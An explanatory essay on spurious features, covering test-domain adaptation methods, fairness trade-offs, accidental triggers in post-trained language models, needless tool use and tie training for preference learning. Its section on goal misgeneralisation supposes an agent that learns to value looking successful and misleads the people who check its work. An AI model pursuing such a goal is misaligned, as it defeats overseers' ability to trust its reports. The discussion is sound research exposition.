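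One could keep a fixed division between core and spurious features by defining the core feature as "a neighbour braking at a crossing", on the grounds that this combination is reliable everywhere. Defining it that way requires knowing about crossings, and here the annotators supplied that knowledge.

### Learning about the shift from unlabelled data

A developer often has unlabeled inputs from the test domain, such as undiagnosed X-rays from a new hospital. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces Stable Feature Boosting, a method that uses a stable feature to learn how an unstable one relates to the label in that domain.

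Suppose that colour now agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so *q* = 0.1. The two labels are equally common. In training, 85% of red pictures had label 1, but in the test domain only 10% do. The developer doesn't know this, but does know that predictions from shape are right 75% of the time for either label. Among the red pictures, these predictions give label 1 to a share of

$$0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25=0.30$$

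The developer can observe this 30% without any labels, and then correct it for the errors that shape makes. Let *ŷ* be the prediction from shape, and let ε₁ and ε₀ be its accuracy on examples with labels 1 and 0. Then

$$P(y=1\mid \text{red})=\frac{P(\hat y=1\mid \text{red})+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1}=\frac{0.30+0.75-1}{0.5}=0.1$$

The developer now knows that red is strong evidence against label 1. Adding up the evidence as before, colour contributes 2.20 to the log-odds and shape 1.10, so colour decides whenever they conflict, this time in the right direction. The combined rule scores 90%, compared with 75% for shape alone. (Eastwood and colleagues draw each predicted label at random with the probability that shape suggests, which changes the numbers in the formula but not the answer.)

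The correction requires shape to be as reliable in the test domain as it was in training, and to be reasonably informative. If shape were right only 51% of the time, the denominator would be 0.02, and a one-percentage-point error in the observed share would become a 50-point error.

The most demanding assumption is that the two cues are independent given the label. Suppose that colour has become pure noise, but that red digits tend to look like label 0. Shape then predicts label 1 for 60% of the red pictures with label 1 and 10% of the red pictures with label 0, with the pattern reversed for green. It is still right 75% of the time for each label. But it predicts label 1 for only 35% of red pictures, so the formula estimates the share of red pictures with label 1 as 0.2, when the true share is 0.5. The combined rule would follow colour and score 50%, compared with 75% for shape alone.

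On synthetic data with *q* = 0.1, ordinary training scored 9.9%, invariant risk minimisation 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%. Stable Feature Boosting also scored 88.6% on a dataset that violates the independence assumption, so a weaker condition may be enough. Gains on real images were smaller. When the test domain was sketches, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%, and on a medical dataset all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned.

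Adapting without a stable cue is riskier. Some methods adjust a model using the test examples on which it is most confident. In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), such a method made a model perform worse on Waterbirds than before adaptation. A model's confidence doesn't indicate whether it is relying on the bird or the background.

### Estimating how often cue and label occur together

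Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, propose another way to adapt, which they call test-time label-shift adaptation. It needs no stable predictor, but someone must have recorded the spurious feature *z* for the training examples. A model learns to predict the label and *z* together. In the test domain, its probabilities are then reweighted by how common each combination has become:

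$$p_{te}(y,z\mid x)\propto p_{tr}(y,z\mid x)\,\frac{p_{te}(y,z)}{p_{tr}(y,z)}$$

To estimate the new shares, the method starts with the shares from training, computes the probability of each combination for every test image, and averages these probabilities to get better estimates. It repeats the last two steps with the updated estimates until they stop changing.

The method assumes that examples with the same label and feature have the same distribution in every environment, and that only the proportion of each combination changes. Unlike Stable Feature Boosting, it doesn't require the two cues to be independent given the label.

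Sun and colleagues tested the adapted model on chest X-rays. In the training data, sex strongly predicted fluid around the lungs, and they varied this correlation in the test data from strongly positive to strongly negative. Models designed to ignore sex performed about equally well throughout. The adapted model matched them when sex no longer predicted the disease and did better when the correlation was strong in either direction. But it did worse than ordinary training on a set of online comments where the most common combination of label and feature became even more common, averaging 85.0% compared with 88.0%.

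Unlabelled data can also fail to show which kind of shift has occurred. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider an outcome with two causes, one of them unobserved:

$$y=c_1+c_2+\text{noise}\qquad\qquad x=c_1-c_2+\text{noise}$$

The developer sees *c*₂ and *x* but not *c*₁. Although *x* doesn't cause the outcome, it gives some information about the missing cause. This may help to explain why Nastl and Hardt's models did better with all the features than with the causal ones alone. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, a model fitted before any shift has these mean squared errors:

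| | Using *c*₂ only | Using *c*₂ and *x* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise with variance 4 in *x* | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise with variance 4 in *c*₁ | 6 | 2.5 |

The developer should drop *x* in the second row and keep it in the third, but *c*₂ and *x* have the same distribution in both, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two shifts. When shifts do change the unlabelled data in different ways, Zuo and Wang's method uses many training environments to learn which changes indicate that a feature has become unreliable. It beat fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, although the gains in predicting income from census data were small.

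### The case for ignoring the feature

All these ways of adapting require data from the test domain, which a developer may not have. For example, a clinic may need an answer for its first patient, before it has collected the dozens or hundreds of images needed to estimate a shift. Sun and colleagues accept that ignoring unstable features is natural in that situation.

Discarding a spurious feature is the safest approach if its link to the label could change greatly. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) notes that only a model that ignores the feature can then have a guarantee on its worst-case error. But the guarantee assumes that the developer has correctly identified the stable features. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) finds that in linear models, the advantage of invariance methods falls sharply when the training data only partly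 determine the worst-case error. These methods fall further short of the best achievable result as shifts grow stronger and more of them are of kinds not seen in training.

People can also cause a shift by responding to the model. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who work out the formula can install more safety features, which reduces accidents, or choose a different colour, which only reduces the premium. Colour might have remained a good predictor if the insurer had never used it, so it could look reliable in past data from any number of cities and still fail once the insurer uses it.

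Even here, the insurer can keep some features that don't cause claims. Kühne and colleagues define the "stable blanket" as the set of features containing the causes of the outcome, its direct effects that manipulation can't affect, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that a model using this set does at least as well as one using only the causes, both against customers who want to make the predictions as wrong as possible and against customers who want a favourable prediction but weigh that against the burden of changing their features. In simulations, a model using all the features did well when customers could change little, but its error rose sharply as they became able to change more.

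The stable blanket can also exclude too much. In one example, the outcome is a coin flip, and a signal reports it either perfectly or with a 10% chance of error, depending on a setting that others control. Because the setting affects the signal, the stable blanket is empty. A model limited to it has no features to use, so it always predicts 50% and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that uses the signal can keep that error at or below 0.09 whatever the setting.

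Fairness is a different kind of reason to remove a spurious feature. Khani and Liang trained a model to detect toxic comments, with identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese" as the spurious features. Removing the terms lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap in accuracy between identity groups fell from 20.5 points to 1.8 among non-toxic comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones. Many people would accept a 1.1-point loss in overall accuracy for smaller gaps, but accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, so the model missed more of the abuse that mentions gay people.

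Unlabelled data can recover some of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label new examples, then trained another model on them without that feature. For lipstick, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, close to the original model's 83.5%. In their linear theory, the new model makes the same predictions as the original on every ordinary example, but changing only the spurious feature no longer affects them. This protects against tampering, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to how the original model treats a group.

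### One cue, four verdicts

Apart from fairness, the right use of a feature depends on what the developer knows about the test domain as well as on the domain itself. The colour cue from the same training data can call for four different decisions:

| Colour's agreement with the label at test | What the developer knows | Sensible use of colour | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | It will stay as in training | Use it as in training | 85% |
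| 85% | It could be anything | Ignore it | 75% |
| 10% | It could be anything | Ignore it | 75% |
| 10% | Its rate, estimated from unlabelled data | Use it in reverse | 90% |

In the last two rows, the test domain and colour's causal role are the same, yet the developer should ignore colour in one and rely on it in the other. None of the main definitions of a spurious feature takes the developer's knowledge into account, so none is enough to decide whether to discard the feature. On the causal view, for example, colour may be spurious in all four rows, but it is the best available cue in two of them.

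We can keep the word "spurious" for features whose link to the label is non-causal or unstable, and treat it as a warning against reusing their training weights. Often the mistake is using the feature as it was used in training, and a developer who knows enough about the test domain can correct that. The insurer can't, because customers will respond to any new weight given to colour. Better knowledge of the test domain also wouldn't answer someone who objects to judging a comment by its identity terms, since that objection doesn't depend on how well the terms predict.

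## Language models and learned rewards, where the test domain is open

The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't know the test domain well enough to make that kind of correction. People ask the same language model to repair a program, translate a letter, explain a diagnosis and comment on a poem, and some of their requests resemble nothing in its training data. Nobody can list all the domains its users will bring, let alone say how often a cue will agree with the right answer in each.

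To build such an assistant, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example requests with good replies. It also learns from preferences, where people compare two replies to the same request and training favours the kind they choose. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and training strengthens the ones that score well, for instance by solving a maths problem.

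Several of the definitions are hard to apply here. The test-domain view needs a value of *q*, which an open test domain doesn't provide. The causal view depends on what we take the label to be. If annotators choose longer replies because they like length, then length is a core feature when the label is "what annotators prefer", but spurious when the label is supposed to be the reply's real quality. People's judgment of what should count therefore has to settle more of the cases, yet the training data record little of that judgment. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that post-training data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely show the full boundary of when it is appropriate. Unlike whether an animal is a cow, whether an assistant should disagree depends on the context, and a few thousand examples of polite disagreement don't settle when it should.

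### Accidental triggers

Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own wording and format. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an assistant built by the research institute Ai2, which published all the training data. One collection of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to disagree when a user is mistaken. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something he didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the replies correct the user. The trained model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

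To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained more models on altered data. Models denied true inventions less often when the data contained fewer of the trick questions or more questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. They still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

Other triggers were harder to foresee. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in one collection of programming exercises, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. Only 220 of roughly 940,000 prompts teach the model who made it, but it sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. When the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the format of a data-extraction exercise, Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The change in format hardly affected a model that had not trained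 on this data.

They found similar oddities in leading commercial models of late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials and "2+5=7?" in none. They didn't trace these replies to Claude's training data, so an accidental pattern there is a likely but unproven explanation.

Grammar can also act as a trigger. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking a subject to something related, such as Paris to France. Each kind of relation had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording said only that the two things were connected. The researchers then had the models complete statements in the usual pattern or in one borrowed from another subject area:

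| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Another subject's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The antonyms are stronger evidence than the last column that the models made little use of meaning, because reversing the sense of the sentence barely affected the answers. In the last column, a statement about a person could call for a birthplace or an occupation, and the wording didn't specify which, so the pattern was the best available guide.

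Shaib and colleagues also tested models on instructions from a public training collection. When judging the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with others, even when synonyms replaced the original words. However, a pattern counted as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so this sorting would produce some of the gap. Shaib and colleagues call their similar results for GPT-4o speculative because they can't confirm that it trained on the collection.

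### A tag that prompts a web search

An assistant acting as an agent also has to choose tools, and it can use one it doesn't need and still answer correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which running Python code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. They put a tag resembling a web-index entry on every factual question, then added the same tag to maths problems in testing.

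On a set of school maths problems, the trained model searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the extra searches.

The reverse experiment produced no clear effect. When the maths problems carried a tag resembling computer code, the model made few extra calls to Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned to use Python reliably, which left no learned behaviour for the tag to trigger. Over the training run, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but accuracy on maths stayed roughly flat. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two tools, with one training run per condition.

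The strength of the correlation also mattered. Another cue was an instruction about how to format the answer. When 80% of the training examples with this cue were factual questions, needless searches rose by 8 to 12 percentage points, but at 70% the effect disappeared.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Preference training raises the problem in a different form, because the model learns what to aim for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

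$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The assistant then trains to produce replies with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the same formula with scores computed from the assistant's own probabilities.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and flattery among the spurious features that learned rewards rely on. Reward models are especially vulnerable to such errors because their scores are used to train the assistant. This training shifts the assistant's replies towards whatever scores highly, so the reward model soon has to score replies unlike the ones people compared for its training data.

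Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, conclude that careful annotators and enough comparisons would not fix this problem. They argue that preference training makes a model's choices depend on every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with no mistaken labels and unlimited data.

The argument comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study DPO when a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features and training changes the scores only slightly. Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average amounts by which the preferred reply leads in quality and in length. If we scale both differences to have a mean square of 1, and ρ is the average of their product, the weights that training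 adds are proportional to

$$\theta_c\propto\frac{\mu_c-\rho\,\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}\qquad\qquad\theta_s\propto\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose preferred replies lead by 0.5 in quality and 0.4 in length, and ρ is 0.6. The weights on quality and length are then in the ratio 0.41 to 0.16, so length counts for more than a third as much as quality. More comparisons from the same source would only make the estimates of these averages more precise. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on length is nonzero whenever μ_s or ρ is nonzero, unless the two terms in its numerator cancel exactly.

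They treat the exception as a coincidence, which is reasonable if the averages can take any values, but the way people choose can force the terms to cancel. In this example, the terms cancel if preferred replies are longer by 0.3 on average, the difference that their higher quality alone would predict. This happens whenever choices depend only on quality and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality. The terms also cancel if the chance of choosing a reply follows the logistic formula with quality as its only input. In that case, DPO with unlimited data gives length no weight even without the small-change approximation.

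A correlation with true value is therefore not enough to give length weight. Length gains weight if annotators like it for its own sake, or if the model's other features measure quality imperfectly and length supplies some of the missing information. It can also gain weight when annotators choose flawlessly, if neither of the convenient relations holds. At least one of these conditions probably applies to most real preference data, so the warning still holds in practice, although the summary states it too broadly.

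An experiment with a small neural network illustrates the gap-filling case. The causal features measured quality with some noise, so the spurious features added information, as colour did when shape was an imperfect predictor. When the spurious correlation reversed in testing, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

### Pairs of equal value

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of replies with equal value but different spurious features. The developer picks the "preferred" reply in each tie at random and trains as usual. If *m* is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

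$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is smallest when *m* is zero. The two replies have the same quality, so only the weights on spurious features can make their scores differ, and training shrinks those weights. In effect, a tie expresses counterfactual invariance as a training example, since it shows the model two values of a property that should not affect the score.

In a simple case, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

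$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\sigma_t^2}$$

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, λ measures how much the spurious features differ within ordinary pairs, and σ_t² measures how much they differ within ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and the spurious features differ five times as much within ties as within ordinary pairs, the fraction is at most 0.32.

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value, but irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated with value almost perfectly in training.

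| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With ties added | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The ties did not hurt performance on familiar data and helped most where the correlation reversed. Ties with less contrast in the irrelevant details raised performance there only to 77%, so the extra data can't explain the whole gain.

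Ties improve accuracy more when they are chosen well. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model without ties, then pick the ties whose two replies it scores most differently. In a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. This works because the researchers built each tie by swapping only irrelevant details. If people had instead judged which replies were tied, a large difference in score might reflect a real difference in quality that they had missed, and the method would then favour mistaken ties.

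### Who knows which pairs tie

A tie is a judgment that two replies have equal value, and it supplies the side information that the theorem of Lin and colleagues requires. A developer who creates a tie by changing a hotel's lobby must already know that the lobby doesn't matter.

Such knowledge can be less specific than a list of spurious features. An annotator can judge two essays equally good without saying how they differ. If the essays differ in length, tone and layout, training on that judgment reduces the model's reliance on all three. This is an advantage over methods that need a named nuisance, especially when nobody can list the test domains.

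The judgments don't have to be exact. In a simulation where the tied pairs differed slightly and randomly in quality, the spurious weights still fell sharply. A consistent bias is worse. Suppose annotators let 100 extra words make up for a missing fact. They will then rate some long replies that lack a fact as equal to short replies that contain it. Training on these pairs pushes the model to score the two equally, so it learns to trade words for facts at the same rate as the annotators. Ties can therefore correct a model's reliance on length only if the annotators don't share it.

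Moya and colleagues say that constructing ties systematically and at scale remains an open problem. Their tests used invented or partly controlled data, so it is uncertain how well the method would reduce flattery or padding in a working assistant.

### Goals that fit the training data

An agent misled by a spurious feature may competently pursue the wrong goal, rather than just give a wrong answer as a classifier would. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

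In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, just as shape and position always went together in Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. The reward was correct in every training level, so the error didn't come from rewarding the wrong thing. Tie training addresses the same kind of error, in which the labels are right but fit more than one goal.

The test domain can also depend on the agent's own abilities. An agent rewarded for completing tasks might come to value looking successful. As long as doing the task is the easiest way to look successful, nobody can tell this goal from the intended one. A more capable agent might be able to mislead the people who check its work. Even a large set of records from weaker agents may contain no case in which the two goals conflict.

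Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, assumes that training data never fully determine a concept. In his approach, concept extrapolation, the system works out several goals that all fit its training, such as "get the coin" and "reach the end", rather than choosing one at the start. When these goals conflict in a new situation, the system asks a person or acts cautiously.

This approach suits an open test domain because people supply the side information when a conflict arises and don't have to foresee it. But it requires the intended goal to be among the candidates, which is hard to ensure because endlessly many goals fit any training set. The system must also notice the conflict before it acts, and the person it asks must be able to tell which outcome is better. That last requirement may be the hardest to meet when the agent could mislead the people checking it.

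### What pretraining supplies

The coin-seeking agent was trained only on its game. A language model is trained on vast amounts of what people have written about coins, hotels and good manners, so it may already have much of the judgment that annotators would otherwise supply. If so, post-training only has to pick out concepts the model has already learned, rather than teach each one from scratch.

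Some of the evidence supports this. Before reinforcement learning, the model in the tool experiments searched the web on at most 0.4% of maths problems, with or without a tag. It already behaved as if maths doesn't call for a search, and the training introduced the needless searches. Yang and colleagues then removed them by having another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and lowering the reward for every needless call. This did not require telling GPT-5 Nano which tag the researchers had used. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with no loss of accuracy.

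Instructions also help, as they did in the feature-strength experiments with Qwen3. Failures became much rarer when Murray and colleagues repeated their search with the detailed instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. But Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions after almost any preceding text, including unrelated examples, so some of the benefit may come from making a prompt look less like the training data.

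Other evidence suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct sum and also called it incorrect. The OLMo-2 models had already been trained on about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) when further training on some 20,000 statements made them rely on grammar. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the accidental patterns that Murray and colleagues measured, so larger size did not prevent the problem. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these patterns and weakened others but did not remove them.

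Pretraining can make a shortcut easier to learn. In the tool experiments, which attached different tags to the same factual questions, a tag resembling a web index raised needless searches by up to 39.2 points, while tags resembling computer code raised them by at most 3.5. The web tag probably had more effect because the model already associated such text with searching.

So far, a pretrained model's judgment seems more dependable when a developer asks for it directly than when training relies on the model to apply it unprompted. The tool judge succeeded on an easy case, though, since hardly anyone would search the web to solve a school maths problem. Deciding whether two essays are equally good is harder, and a judge trained on human preferences may, like the annotators, favour longer essays.
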